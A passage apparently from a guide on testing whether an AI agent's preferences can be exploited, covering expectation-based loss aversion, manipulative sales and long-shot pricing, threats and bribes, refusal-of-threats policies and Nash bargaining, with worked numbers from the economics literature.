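| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |

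Suppose David and John are equally likely to face two situations. In one, they have mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, but John vetoes the swap. In the other, they have anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni, but David vetoes the swap. With the vetoes, David averages 2 and John 1.5. If both agree in advance to give up these vetoes, they still get anchovy half the time, but they get pepperoni instead of mushroom the other half. David then averages 2.5 and John 2.

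If one situation is more common than the other, the two committee members can use a lottery to decide when a veto lapses, so that anchovy still comes up equally often. By the same reasoning, a single agent with incomplete preferences has a reason to commit to more complete ones. Wentworth lists several gaps in the argument. The members ignore the future when they trade but plan for it when they make the agreement, and they may disagree about which offers are likely.

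Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) distinguishes two properties. An agent is unexploitable if its preferences never force it into a sure loss. It is opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss and never passes up a sure gain. Petersen proposes a rule, meant to secure both properties, under which the agent chooses between whole plans instead of single trades.

Two short sequences show the difference. In both, the agent holds A and can swap it for B. If it swaps, the outsider offers A− for B in one sequence and A+ for B in the other.

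| Rule for options the agent cannot rank | Result when A− comes last | Result when A+ comes last |
|---|---|---|
| Always swap | A− | A+ |
| Always keep the current option | A | A |
| Never take anything worse than an option already turned down | A or B | A, B or A+ |
| Rule out any plan whose result is worse than another plan's | A or B | B or A+ |

An agent that starts with A and ends with A− has taken a loss, and an outsider profits from it. An agent that ends with A when it could have had A+ has missed a gain, which may benefit nobody, and has no less than it started with. Only the loss is exploitation by the definition used here, but a principal who wanted the extra dollar would still object to the missed gain.

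It is unclear whether choosing between plans preserves incomplete preferences in practice. In a discussion of Petersen's rule, Wentworth objected that once the agent picks a plan, it behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Petersen replied that picking B over A+ once does not show a preference for B, because the agent might pick A+ the next time. A tester should therefore give the agent the same choice several times, from different starting points, before concluding that it has a fixed ranking.

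## Testing whether an outsider can profit from the agent's expectations and its view of odds

The trades in the last section drained agents whose reference point follows their holdings. If the reference point is what the agent expects, a seller can profit from a single sale by influencing the expectation first. An agent that gives too much weight to small chances can also be exploited with a single offer, whatever its reference point.

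The earlier shoe example from Kőszegi and Rabin's model gave gain-loss utility the same weight as ordinary value. If the weight is η (eta), a gain of x adds ηx and a loss of x subtracts ηλx. For a good with ordinary value v and price p, a buyer who expected not to buy values buying at v − p + ηv − ηλp and going home at 0. One who expected to buy values buying at v − p and going home at −ηλv + ηp. The highest acceptable prices are therefore

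$$p_{\text{not expecting}} = \frac{1+\eta}{1+\eta\lambda}\,v \qquad\qquad p_{\text{expecting}} = \frac{1+\eta\lambda}{1+\eta}\,v$$

With η = 1 and λ = 2.25, these maximum prices are 0.62v and 1.63v. For a buyer who thought it might buy at p, the maximum is between the two.

| Expected chance of buying | Highest acceptable price for a good worth 100 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 61.5 |
| 25% | 78.7 |
| 50% | 100 |
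| 75% | 127.0 |
| 100% | 162.5 |

The λ in this model differs from the λ that experimenters observe, because ordinary value also counts. A unit lost weighs 1 + ηλ and a unit gained weighs 1 + η, so with η = 1, λ = 2.25 makes losses only about 1.6 times as heavy as gains. The usual two-to-one ratio requires λ = 3.

For this exploit to work, the buyer must also count gains and losses in goods and money separately. Heidhues and Kőszegi (2014) point out in *Regular prices and sales* that a buyer who subtracts the price from the good's value, v, before looking for a gain or loss will pay up to v and no more, whatever it expected. A designer who wants expectations in the utility function for some other reason can remove this weakness by making the agent subtract price from value first.

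### Occasional low prices

If the price is fixed and known in advance, a buyer who picks the best plan it would actually carry out pays at most 100, as in the shoe example. Heidhues and Kőszegi show that a seller can get more by varying the price. Suppose the seller announces that the price will be 61.5 one time in five and 124.6 otherwise. The buyer has three plans to consider.

- **Never buy.** This would be worth 0, but the buyer would not stick to it. Even a buyer who expected to go without will buy at 61.5.
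- **Buy only at the low price.** The buyer would stick to this, but it leaves a one-in-five chance of getting the good, so going without feels partly like a loss. The plan is worth 7.7 in ordinary value minus 32.3 in gain-loss utility, or −24.6.
- **Buy at either price.** The buyer now gets the good for certain and is unsure only about the price. The plan is worth −12.0 in ordinary value minus 12.6 in gain-loss utility, also −24.6.

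Heidhues and Kőszegi assume that an indifferent buyer buys, so this one pays 112 on average for something worth 100. If the low price $p_L$ comes up with probability s, the highest regular price the seller can charge is

$$p_H = v + \frac{2\eta(\lambda-1)\,s\,p_L}{1+\eta(\lambda-1)\,s}$$

The buyer knows the prices, the odds and its own future behaviour, so nobody has deceived it. When it sees the low price, it takes its expectations as given and ignores that its readiness to buy at that price raised them. If the good costs 105 to make, which is more than it is worth to anyone, the seller still earns 7 on average.

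The seller can do better with several low prices. If the buyer expects just a 5% chance of paying 61.5, it will also buy at any price up to 64.6, which raises its expectations again. For λ = 3, Heidhues and Kőszegi calculate that the best low prices run from 0.5v to 0.81v and the best regular price is 1.47v, for an average of about 1.16v.

Loss aversion about money protects the buyer because it makes unexpected payments more painful. In a variant where the buyer compares only goods with its expectations, the seller never has to charge less than v. With λ = 2.25, the seller's best prices are spread evenly between 100 and 162.5, and the buyer pays about 131 on average.

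Supermarkets combine a steady regular price with frequent sales, but their temporary prices average 22% below the regular price, while the reductions in the λ = 3 example range from 45% to 66%. Heidhues and Kőszegi know of no compelling evidence on how much their mechanism matters compared with other explanations of sales.

### Scarce bargains

A seller with two similar goods can create the same uncertainty by running out of one of them. *Selling Substitute Goods to Loss-Averse Consumers* (Rosato, 2013) gives an example with λ = 3, scaled here to round numbers. The better good is worth 300 to the buyer and costs 180 to supply, and the other is worth 200 and costs 100. A seller who always has the better good in stock can charge 300 and earn 120.

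Suppose the seller instead offers the better good, worth 300, at 150, announces that only a quarter of buyers will get it, and charges 300 for the substitute. The bargain is cheap enough that a buyer wouldn't stick to a plan to stay away. A plan to buy only the bargain is worth −131, because it carries a three-in-four chance of going home with nothing after hoping for the better good. A plan to buy the substitute if the bargain is gone is also worth −131, so the buyer pays 300 for a good worth 200.

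On average the buyer pays 262.5 for goods worth 225, a loss of 37.5. The remaining 94 of the buyer's total loss is gain-loss disutility. The seller loses 30 on each bargain but earns 142.5 on average. Stocking more bargains would raise buyers' expectations, so they would accept a higher price for the substitute, but fewer of them would need it.

The better product is often more effective as bait, because missing it feels like a bigger loss. On Black Friday in 2011, the electronics chain Best Buy offered a limited number of 50-inch televisions for $599.99 and charged $799.99 for a similar set with a lower resolution. Rosato also cites a survey of grocery shoppers who had found an item sold out, in which 40% bought a substitute, 49% went to another store, and 11% postponed or cancelled the purchase. The survey is weak evidence for the model, since people who have run out of coffee need to buy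 some whether or not they feel a loss.

US guidelines on bait advertising allow such offers if the seller discloses that stock is limited. Disclosure doesn't help this buyer, because the scheme works through the buyer's accurate knowledge of the odds.

### Refusing a free chance

An agent whose choice resets its expectations can turn down a free lottery ticket, as described earlier. For such an agent, a free chance p of winning g is worth

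$$p\,g - \eta(\lambda-1)\,p(1-p)\,g$$

With η = 1 and λ = 2.25, the agent values a ticket with a 10% chance of winning 100 at 10 − 11.25 = −1.25, so it refuses the ticket. The 10 is the average prize, and the 11.25 is the net utility lost from comparing each result with the other one the agent expected. If the agent already holds the ticket, an outsider can charge it up to 1.25 to take the ticket away.

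This agent refuses any free ticket with less than a 20% chance of winning. In *A Behavioral Analysis of Stochastic Reference Dependence*, Masatlioglu and Raymond (2016) prove that when η = 1, such an agent always prefers better odds of better results only if λ is between 0 and 2. The agent refuses a free ticket with an even chance of winning only when λ exceeds 3, so a tester should also try tickets with small chances.

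Masatlioglu and Raymond also prove that when λ is in the safe range, the agent chooses exactly like one that has no reference point but distorts probabilities. With λ = 2, for example, it treats a free 10% chance as if it were 1%. So if an agent undervalues small chances, a tester can't tell from those choices alone whether the cause is loss aversion or probability weighting.

### Long shots

The weights in prospect theory distort small chances of a gain in the other direction. Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 formula was

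$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\bigl(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\bigr)^{1/\gamma}}$$

with γ = 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. It gives a one-in-a-million chance of a gain a weight of about 0.00022, more than 200 times its probability. With the 1992 value function, losing $100 weighs 2.25 × 100^0.88, or about 129. The agent will risk $100 if the prize x satisfies

$$0.00022 \times x^{0.88} \ge 129$$

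which requires about $3.6 million. On average that prize costs the seller only $3.60.

| Chance of winning | Prize needed for a $100 stake | Average cost of the prize |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $6,300 | $63 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $31,000 | $31 |
| 1 in a million | $3.6 million | $3.60 |
| 1 in a billion | $435 million | $0.44 |

Azevedo and Gottlieb (2012), in *Risk-neutral firms can extract unbounded profits from consumers with prospect theory preferences*, prove that a seller's profit from such gambles has no upper limit, under conditions that nearly all the formulas in the literature satisfy. With the 1992 numbers, for example, if the seller multiplies the stake and the prize by 1,000, both sides of the inequality grow by the same factor, so the agent still accepts. The seller's average profit rises from $96 to $96,000.

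Removing one ingredient at a time shows which of them makes the agent accept the one-in-a-million gamble for $100.

| Preferences | Prize needed | Average cost of the prize |
|---|---|---|
| All three ingredients | $3.6 million | $3.60 |
| No loss aversion (λ = 1) | $1.4 million | $1.40 |
| No diminishing sensitivity (exponent of 1) | $1.0 million | $1.00 |
| No probability weighting | $1.7 billion | $1,700 |

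Without probability weighting, the seller would lose money on the offer. Loss aversion helps the agent here by making it demand a larger prize. A designer who removes loss aversion by setting λ to 1, in order to protect the agent from manipulated expectations, therefore makes long shots more profitable for the seller.

An outsider can exploit an agent without relying on the agent's reference point. In *Risk Robust Mechanism Design for a Prospect Theoretic Buyer*, Liu, Miller and Psomas study a buyer who values every dollar equally and weights gains and losses so consistently that the reference point has no effect. A seller can still extract unlimited revenue from this buyer.

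### Gamblers who never stop

A series of small gambles can ruin an agent that would refuse to risk everything at once. Suppose an agent with the 1992 preferences measures gains and losses from its present wealth, and plans to gamble until it has either lost $1 or won $99. If the chance of winning is 0.6%, the plan loses 40 cents on average. The agent values it at about +0.2, because it gives the 0.6% chance of winning a weight of 4.1%.

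The agent nearly always loses the dollar. It had planned to stop at this point, but the same plan is now just as attractive from its new, lower wealth. Ebert and Strack prove in *Until the Bitter End* that such an agent never stops if it is naive, meaning it doesn't foresee abandoning its plan. In a casino with unfavorable odds, it keeps gambling until it is bankrupt. The result holds for any reference point, including one that moves, as long as probability weighting is strong enough compared with loss aversion.

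Such an agent may also hold an asset forever. Ebert and Strack apply the result to someone with an option that would pay if exercised now but is likely to lose value. The person keeps waiting for an unlikely rise, never exercises the option and ends up with nothing.

The agent does need access to lopsided gambles. In earlier work by Nicholas Barberis, gamblers could make at most five even-odds bets. They could create a small chance of a large win by planning to stop after losses, but only while enough rounds remained, so they eventually stopped. Ebert and Strack show that the same kind of agent never stops if it can bet on a single roulette number, however short or long the horizon. A tester should therefore include bets at long odds and ask the agent for its plan at the start and after each loss.

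### Does competition, a bound on utility or foresight help?

Heidhues and Kőszegi find that competition can end the pricing schemes. If two sellers announce their prices and odds before the buyer chooses between them, both settle on a fixed price, because a manipulative offer would drive the buyer to the other seller. A seller also needs a way to commit to the low prices, because once the buyer expects to buy, the seller would rather charge the regular price every time.

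Sales also stop attracting buyers if checking the price takes enough effort. In an earlier draft of *Regular Prices and Sales*, Heidhues and Kőszegi (2011) note that a buyer whom such sales would harm has a reason not to make prices easy to check. By the same logic, a purchasing program that automatically monitors every price loses this protection.

Competition protects the agent less reliably against long shots. Azevedo and Gottlieb show that for any gamble there is another that both the seller and the buyer prefer, so in standard models neither a monopolist nor competing sellers ever reach a stable offer.

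Capping the value the agent places on gains limits the seller's profit. If the 1992 agent valued every gain above $1 million the same, it would stake at most $28 on a one-in-a-million chance and 23 cents on a one-in-a-billion chance. The seller would still profit from both, but could no longer keep increasing its profit by offering larger prizes.

A limit on how bad losses can feel has the opposite effect. Hinnosaar (2016), in *On the impossibility of protecting risk-takers*, proves that a seller can make unlimited profits from buyers who don't distort probabilities exactly when the buyers' average harm per dollar lost approaches zero as losses grow. The 1992 value function meets this condition, so unlimited profits are possible even without probability weighting. An agent that counts an object as a gain of 100 would accept it for free with a 1-in-7,450 chance of having to pay $1 million,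 an average payment of $134. If it treated all losses above $1 million as equally bad, it would accept the same chance of owing $1 billion, an average of about $134,000.

The seller doesn't have to offer an explicit lottery. In Hinnosaar's auction, the highest bidder gets the object and pays either nothing or a huge sum, depending on the second-highest bid. The buyers' budgets are the main limit on the seller, since nobody can collect $1 billion from an agent with $1 million.

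Liu and colleagues are more optimistic about restricting what sellers may offer. In three of the four restricted kinds of selling they study, even a seller who knows exactly how the buyer distorts probabilities can earn at most a constant multiple of what the seller would earn from simple fixed prices. The two results are compatible because Liu and colleagues assume that each dollar lost hurts as much as the last. A designer who wants to rely on rules about acceptable offers should therefore keep the agent's utility linear in losses, and add a firm spending limit in case the rules fail.

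Foresight helps against endless gambling if the agent can also commit to its original plan. It doesn't help against a single long-shot bet, which the agent accepts knowing the odds, or against the occasional low prices, where the buyer foresees everything and still pays 112 on average.

A binding rule helps with those prices, but the best rule depends on whether the buyer's disappointment matters. A rule never to pay more than 100 leaves the buyer with the second plan, which it values at −24.6, no better than before. If the buyer is a person whose disappointment matters, only committing to stay away brings the loss to zero. If the buyer is acting for a principal who cares only about goods and money, the price limit turns an average loss of 12 into an average gain of 7.7.

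## Testing how easily the agent is threatened or bribed

An outsider can profit from the agent without selling it anything, by saying what it will do if the agent refuses a demand. Kiener defines coercion as the use of force or threats to control what a person does, and most philosophers hold that offers cannot coerce. But in both threats and offers, the speaker says they will do one thing if the listener does another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that "your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a company selling a life-saving drug.

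### Telling a threat from an offer

The usual way to tell a threat from an offer is to compare the outcome the listener would like less with a baseline. A robber makes a threat because he would harm people who keep their money, and they would normally come to no harm. If someone declines to buy a holiday from a salesman, she is no worse off than before, so he has made her an offer.

When the expected and the morally required courses of events differ, Nozick uses the one the listener prefers as the baseline. The slave in his example, described earlier, prefers the moral one. Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, recounts a case where the listener prefers the expected one. A drug supplier normally sells an addict a dose for $20, but one day he also demands that the addict do an unpleasant task. Morally he should supply nothing, so by that baseline he is making an offer. But the addict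 would rather just pay the usual $20, so Nozick counts the demand as a threat.

Michael Gorr objected that if preferences settle the difficult cases, they should settle all of them. Customers would prefer free electricity, so every warning about an unpaid bill would then count as a threat. Harry Frankfurt pointed out that if the baseline is what the person expects, an ordinary price rise counts as a threat. Alan Wertheimer kept only the moral baseline, and added that a threat coerces only if the victim has no reasonable choice but to give in. His account makes it hard to describe justified coercion, such as law enforcement. Joel Feinberg dropped baselines and measured the pressure on the victim, so on his account a very tempting offer can coerce.

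Zimmerman argues that an offer is coercive if the person making it actively keeps the recipient from a better starting point that was feasible. Suppose a factory owner kidnaps a worker, leaves him on an island and offers him a bad job there the next day. A second owner, who had no part in the kidnapping, offers him an equally bad job. Both exploit the worker, but only the kidnapper coerces him.

This test suits a designer because records may show what an outsider did before making its offer. An agent that compares everything with its present holdings would miss the difference between the two job offers, since either job is better than starving on a beach.

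### What a threat costs the person making it

Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, reserves the word "threat" for an act that the speaker would prefer not to carry out. A landowner who tells a trespasser he will shoot, but would rather not, is making a threat, while one who says he will call the police, and would want to do so anyway, is giving a warning.

Schelling also observes that someone who makes a promise gives something up when it succeeds, while someone who makes a threat does so when it fails. A person who buys a favour for 40 pays 40 each time, but a person who gets it with a threat pays nothing if the target gives in, however severe the threat. A threatener who is sure of success therefore has little reason to keep the threat small.

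The chance of failure supplies a reason. In Schelling's model, the target gets 0 by complying, 1 by refusing unharmed and −X if the threatener punishes the refusal. The threatener gets 1 if the target complies, 0 if it refuses and −Y if the threatener then punishes it. If the threatener commits to punishing a refusal with probability q, the target complies when

$$q > \frac{1}{1+X}$$

If the threat also has a probability F of failing whatever its size, for example because the target never hears it, its average value to the threatener is 1 − F − FqY. With X = Y = 9 and F = 0.2, threatening a punishment that is certain to follow (q = 1) is worth −1 to the threatener, while threatening one with q just above 10% is worth about 0.62. Schelling's example of a partial threat is rocking a boat. People believe a passenger who has started rocking it, even though they wouldn't believe a vow to drown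 everyone aboard.

### When the agent gives in

Suppose the agent can either concede C or refuse and suffer a harm H with probability q. With linear absolute utility, it concedes if C ≤ qH, which is Schelling's condition with C = 1 and H = 1 + X. If q = 0.5, it will give up as much as 0.50H.

With the 1992 value function and plain probabilities, the limit depends on how the agent counts the concession. If it gives up something it already counts as its own, both sides of the comparison are losses and λ cancels:

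$$2.25\,C^{0.88} \le q \times 2.25\,H^{0.88} \quad\Rightarrow\quad C \le q^{1/0.88}\,H$$

If it only forgoes a gain, and values gains and losses separately, λ stays on one side:

$$C^{0.88} \le q \times 2.25\,H^{0.88} \quad\Rightarrow\quad C \le (2.25\,q)^{1/0.88}\,H$$

The table gives the largest concession the agent will make. The rows with decision weights use the 1992 formula for losses.

| Chance of harm | Linear absolute utility | Concession is a loss | Concession is a gain forgone |
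|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50H | 0.45H | 1.14H |
| 50%, with decision weights | – | 0.41H | 1.02H |
| 5% | 0.05H | 0.03H | 0.08H |
| 5%, with decision weights | – | 0.08H | 0.21H |

An agent that counts the concession as a forgone gain will give up 114 units to avoid an even chance of losing 100. Measured only in units, it would lose less by suffering the harm for certain. Setting λ to 1 would fix this, but would not change the results in the column where the concession counts as a loss.

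Decision weights make small risks more useful to a threatener. In Schelling's example, where the concession is a tenth as large as the harm, a linear agent gives in at a 10% risk of the harm. An agent that counts the concession as a gain forgone gives in at about 6%, or at about 2% if it also uses decision weights. The threatener shares that risk, so an agent that gives in at a lower risk is safer to threaten.

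A tester can look for the effect by fixing the harm and its probability, then raising the demand until the agent refuses. The tester does this twice, describing the concession first as giving something up and then as forgoing a gain. Under the second description, the 1992 agent accepts demands up to 2.25^(1/0.88), or about 2.5, times as large, whatever the probability of the harm. An agent with absolute utility has the same limit under both descriptions.

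### When the agent takes a bribe

The same factor of 2.5 protects the agent from bribes. If it must give up G to get a bribe B, it accepts only when

$$B^{0.88} \ge 2.25\,G^{0.88} \quad\Rightarrow\quad B \ge 2.5\,G$$

A linear agent accepts any bribe above G. The protection covers only what the agent counts as a loss. If the cost falls entirely on the principal and does not enter the agent's utility, G is zero and the agent accepts any bribe.

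The protection also wears off once the agent expects the bribe. Suppose a supplier pays the agent 10 a month for a favour. At first the agent will give up no more than 4 in return. Once it expects the payment, going without would be a loss of 10, so it will give up as much as 10 to keep it. Once it also expects to give something up for the favour, stopping would mean losing the 10 and gaining back what it gives up, so it will continue as long as it gives up no more than 25.

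The supplier can raise its demand to 25 if it does so gradually. An agent used to giving up 4 will accept a rise to nearly 12, and once it is used to that, it will accept a further rise. The payment stays at 10, but what began as a bribe has become a threat to withhold the payment, much like the drug supplier's demand. A linear agent with absolute utility never gives up more than 10.

A threatener can lower the baseline. In an example that Zimmerman takes from Daniel Lyons, a dictator removes all civil rights and then gives them back one at a time in return for disagreeable tasks. Each exchange is an offer compared with life under the dictatorship, but Zimmerman counts it as coercive because the dictator took the rights away.

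### Deterrence and compellence

A deterrent threat is meant to keep the target from starting something, while a compellent threat is meant to make it act or stop what it is doing. Schelling distinguishes them by who has to move next. If one driver parks across a road, the other driver has to decide whether to collide. To make the parked car move, the other driver has to set a course that will hit it unless it moves. Compellence therefore often takes the form of a punishment that continues until the target complies.

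Many strategists believe that deterrence is easier than compellence. *Deterrence, Compellence, and Prospect Theory* argues that expected utility theory gives no reason for this unless outside factors consistently favour deterrence. Prospect theory does, if a deterred target forgoes a gain and a compelled one suffers a loss. With the numbers above and even odds, a concession of 100 requires a threatened harm of about 87 for deterrence and 220 for compellence.

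In the paper's experiments, deterrence took less effort than expected and compellence took more, which is the direction the formulas here predict. The relative effort also fell as the stakes grew, substantially for deterrence and slightly for compellence. The formulas don't explain this decline, because in them the harm needed is always the same multiple of the concession.

Targets of deterrence don't always see restraint as giving up a gain. A government that expects to lose an ally unless it attacks may see restraint as a loss, and it is then as hard to deter as to compel. Berejikian and Zwald found that rewording the possible results of military options changed how much risk members of the public would accept and whether they would escalate. They also note that prospect theory doesn't explain how people come to frame a choice, so a threatener can't use it to predict which description the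 target will adopt.

Historical success rates are weak evidence of how readily targets give in, because success also depends on how much threateners demand. Dziubinski (2004), in *Compellence*, found that successful compellence between states fell sharply after the Second World War, while attempts continued at their earlier rate. Targets may have become less willing to concede, but that is only one possible cause. Sechser, in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, shows that stronger coercers make riskier demands and that coercers ask less of targets they believe to be resolute, so threats can succeed more often against more resolute targets. In 1939 Stalin, confident that Finland would not fight, barely reduced his demands for territory and bases. Finland refused, and perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers died in the war that followed.

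For example, suppose an outsider thinks there is a 60% chance that the agent will concede up to 80, and that otherwise it will concede up to 40. If the outsider loses 10 when a threat fails, demanding 80 is worth 44 on average and demanding 40 is worth 40, so the outsider demands 80 and fails 40% of the time. If the loss is 30, demanding 80 is worth only 36, so the outsider demands 40 and always succeeds. The success rate differs even though the agent is the same, so a tester should record how much the agent concedes as well as how often.

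### Bribes and threats together

The political scientist Alexander George, whose work Levy reviews, studied the use of inducements alongside coercive threats. Criminals have long combined the two. Colombian judges and officials working against the drug trade often received the message "plata o plomo?" (silver or lead). *Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) models a group that wants a favour from an official and can offer a bribe b, threaten a punishment p, or do both.

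Doing the favour costs the official k, through guilt or the risk of getting caught. The official earns a wage w and agrees if

$$w + b - k \ge w - p \quad\Rightarrow\quad b \ge k - p$$

The group offers no more than it must, so b + p = k. The official ends up with w − p whether they agree or refuse.

The group pays the bribe when the official agrees and carries out the punishment when the official refuses. Some officials can't agree, perhaps because someone is watching them or they are incorruptible. The group doesn't know which ones they are and punishes them too. Suppose k = 10, and a bribe or punishment of size x lowers the group's payoff by x²/2.

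| Officials able to agree | Threat | Bribe | Smallest favour worth pursuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| 50% | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 10% | 1 | 9 | 45 |
| Any share, if only bribes are possible | 0 | 10 | 50 |

When nearly everyone agrees, the group rarely has to carry out its threats, so it relies on threats and pays only small bribes. A small bribe can therefore indicate a large threat, and a tester who looks only at what the agent received may underestimate the pressure on it. A group can also make many people comply while carrying out very few threats. In 2002 the Colombian guerrilla group FARC told 463 mayors to resign. Two months later, it had killed two mayors and 222 had resigned.

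Loss aversion does little to protect an official from a combination of bribes and threats. Suppose λ = 2, the official counts the bribe as a gain and both k and the punishment as losses, and 90% of officials can agree. Loss aversion then raises the smallest favour worth pursuing from 50 to 200 if only bribes are possible, but only from 5 to 5.4 if threats are possible too, because the group relies more on threats.

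A principal can make bribery less attractive by punishing it, which raises k. Levine, Weinschelbaum and Zurita (2025) find that corrupt politicians pass up small bribes if voters can commit to removing only the politicians caught taking bribes, and that elections give no protection without this commitment. In the first row of the table, doubling k to 20 raises the smallest favour worth pursuing from 5 to 20. But it also doubles the threat to 18, and officials the group still targets are worse off. Dal Bó and colleagues argue that this is why threats keep able people out of public office.

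### Refusing threats as a policy

Threats benefit whoever makes them only if some targets give in. An agent could therefore ignore, as a policy, any harm that the other side would not inflict if it knew that threats fail. It could still respond to warnings. For example, an agent trespassing on someone's land would leave if the landowner was going to call the police anyway, but would ignore a threat to shoot that he made only to get it to leave.

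The agent has to settle on the policy before a threat arrives, because once it will certainly suffer a harm of 100 unless it concedes 40, conceding is the smaller loss. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* describes agents that use updateless decision theory, meaning they choose the best overall rule for responding to situations and follow it even when another action looks better at the time. Such an agent can refuse a threat if having a rule of refusing prevents enough threats.

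Whether it does depends on how well outsiders predict the agent. Suppose an outsider threatens only when it predicts that the agent will give in, is right with probability a, and always carries out a threat that fails. An agent that gives in loses aC on average, and one that refuses loses (1 − a)H. Refusing is better if

$$a > \frac{H}{H + C}$$

With H = 100 and C = 40, refusing loses less on average than giving in only if the outsider predicts the agent's response correctly more than 71% of the time. At 95% accuracy, an agent that refuses loses 5 on average and one that gives in loses 38. At 50%, the losses are 50 and 20. An agent that refuses loses nothing against a perfect predictor, because it never receives a threat.

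Some outsiders don't or can't predict whether an agent will give in before they threaten it. The group in the *Plata o Plomo?* model, for example, punishes every official who refuses, including those it could never have bought. Refusal helps in this model only if it is common. An official who refuses suffers a punishment of 9 when 90% of the others can be bought, but only 1 when 10% can.

An outsider may also punish one target to frighten the next. Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella (2005), in *Reputation When Threats and Transfers Are Available*, study someone who approaches a series of officials, each of whom wants 3 for a favour. A punishment costs the threatener 1 and the official 1.3. Suppose there are ten officials, who think there is a 10% chance that the threatener always punishes refusal. By the paper's formulas, even a threatener who isn't of that type will punish any refusal by the first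 six, and gets their favours for 1.7 each. If a fifth of officials always refuse, this threatener still punishes any refusal by the first five.

This makes the policy ambiguous. The threatener would not punish if it knew that threats failed against everyone, but it would if they failed only against this agent. A designer has to specify which case the policy refers to. If it refers to the first, the agent ignores harms that its own refusal can't prevent.

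**Rival commitments.** A threatener can commit too. Schelling concludes that whoever commits first wins, provided the other side finds out in time. If each commits without knowing about the other, both get the worst outcome. Suppose the outsider loses 30 by carrying out a threat, and the other numbers are as before. The outsider then expects to benefit from committing to punish only if it puts the chance of refusal below 40/70, or about 57%. If the agent's policy doesn't affect that estimate, refusing only raises the agent's loss from 40 to 100 whenever the outsider has committed.

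Baumann adds that a strong commitment not to give in hurts threateners, who may punish the agent to discourage others from making the same commitment. They would target whatever the agent values most. He does not consider this objection decisive, but suggests that an agent might introduce a surrogate goal before committing, so that any such punishment falls on that goal.

**Disputed baselines.** To apply the policy, the agent has to know what the other side would do if threats failed. In the contract talks, the client offers terms that would leave the agent with 105 and says it will walk away if the agent refuses, which would leave the agent with 60. If another supplier has already accepted the same terms, the client is giving a warning, and refusing leaves the agent 45 worse off. If the client has no other supplier and would stay after a refusal, it is making a threat. Baumann considers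 it quite difficult to distinguish threats from mutually beneficial trade.

The client can also make a threat look like a warning. Schelling lists ways to do this, such as handing the decision to someone who wants to carry out the punishment. The harm will then follow whether or not threats work. The agent therefore has to ask whether the client would have made the arrangement if it had known that threats fail. The answer depends on the client's reasons, which the agent may be unable to observe.

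Two agents that both refuse threats can fail to reach a deal that would benefit them both. Suppose they have 200 units to divide, and one regards any offer below 110 as a threat while the other regards any offer below 100 as one. No division satisfies both, because they would need 210 units. If they get 60 and 40 without a deal, they lose 100 units in total because each refuses what it regards as a threat.

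## Choosing the fallback outcome in a negotiation

Two agents that both refuse threats can still reach a deal if they share a rule for dividing what they stand to gain. The best-known rule comes from the mathematician John Nash. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, proposed that the parties choose the deal that maximises

$$(u_1 - d_1)(u_2 - d_2)$$

where u₁ and u₂ are their utilities from the deal, and d₁ and d₂ are their utilities at the disagreement point, or fallback.

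Suppose two parties divide 100 units and value every unit equally. If both get nothing without a deal, the product is x(100 − x), which is largest when each gets 50. If the second party would have 40 without a deal, the product is x(60 − x), so the first gets 30 and the second 70. Raising the second party's fallback by 40 is therefore worth 20 to it. When the parties divide a total of T, the first party gets

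$$x_1 = \frac{T + d_1 - d_2}{2}$$

Only the difference between the fallbacks matters. A party gains half a unit for each unit by which it raises its own fallback or lowers the other side's.

Nash derived the product from a few conditions. No other deal should be better for both sides than the chosen one, and parties in identical positions should gain equally. Removing deals that the parties would not have chosen should leave the result unchanged, as should changing the unit or the zero of either utility scale. To see why these conditions lead to the product, we can rescale the utilities so that the fallback is (0, 0) and the deal with the largest product is (1, 1). No available deal can then have utilities that add up to more than 2, because some lottery between that deal and (1, 1) would have a larger product. We can then add imaginary deals until the set is symmetrical, still with no total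 above 2. The first two conditions require the parties to choose (1, 1) from this larger set, and they must still choose it when the imaginary deals are removed.

The rule also works when the parties can't pay each other. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter possessions such as a book, a pen and a knife. In the swap with the largest product of gains, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. If their utilities were amounts of money and they could pay each other, the best swap would create a total gain of 18, and each would get 9.

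### What counts as the fallback?

An option to walk away is not always a fallback in Nash's sense. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein modelled bargainers who take turns making offers while delay shrinks the total. If a bargainer in this model can leave at any time, that option affects the deal only when leaving is worth more than staying. Someone who can leave with 40 of the 100 units, but would get about 50 by bargaining, gains nothing from the option.

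The strength that produces a good fallback may also help a party in the bargaining itself. *A theory of agreements in the shadow of conflict* (Esteban and Sákovics, 2008) describes two siblings who inherit ten euros. If they fight over the money, lawyers take seven euros, and the siblings end up with two and one. Nash's rule splits the seven saved euros equally, so the siblings get 5.5 and 4.5. Esteban and Sákovics argue that the siblings could also fight over the seven euros, and then over whatever remained after each partial agreement. If the stronger sibling always gets twice as much as the other from a fight, the final division is 6.67 and 3.33.

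Both approaches assume that everyone knows what would happen without a deal. *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (2022) considers parties who each know only their own fallback. In one case, both are known to prefer a 50–50 lottery to disagreement. Any procedure that treats them alike and always reaches an efficient agreement must then prescribe that lottery, however much each dislikes disagreement. A designer who wants an agent's deals to reflect its fallback may therefore have to find a way to prove what the fallback is or accept that some talks will fail.

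### When threats set the fallback

Nash's 1950 paper assumes that neither party can affect the other's well-being without its consent. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extends the theory to parties that can. Each party first commits to what it will do if the talks fail, and the result of these commitments becomes the fallback. The product rule then selects the deal.

For example, suppose an agent and its client can each join or leave a shared project. The table gives the agent's payoff, the client's payoff and, in brackets, the agent's lead.

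| | Client joins | Client leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Agent joins | 120, 80 (+40) | 30, 40 (−10) |
| Agent leaves | 60, 10 (+50) | 60, 40 (+20) |

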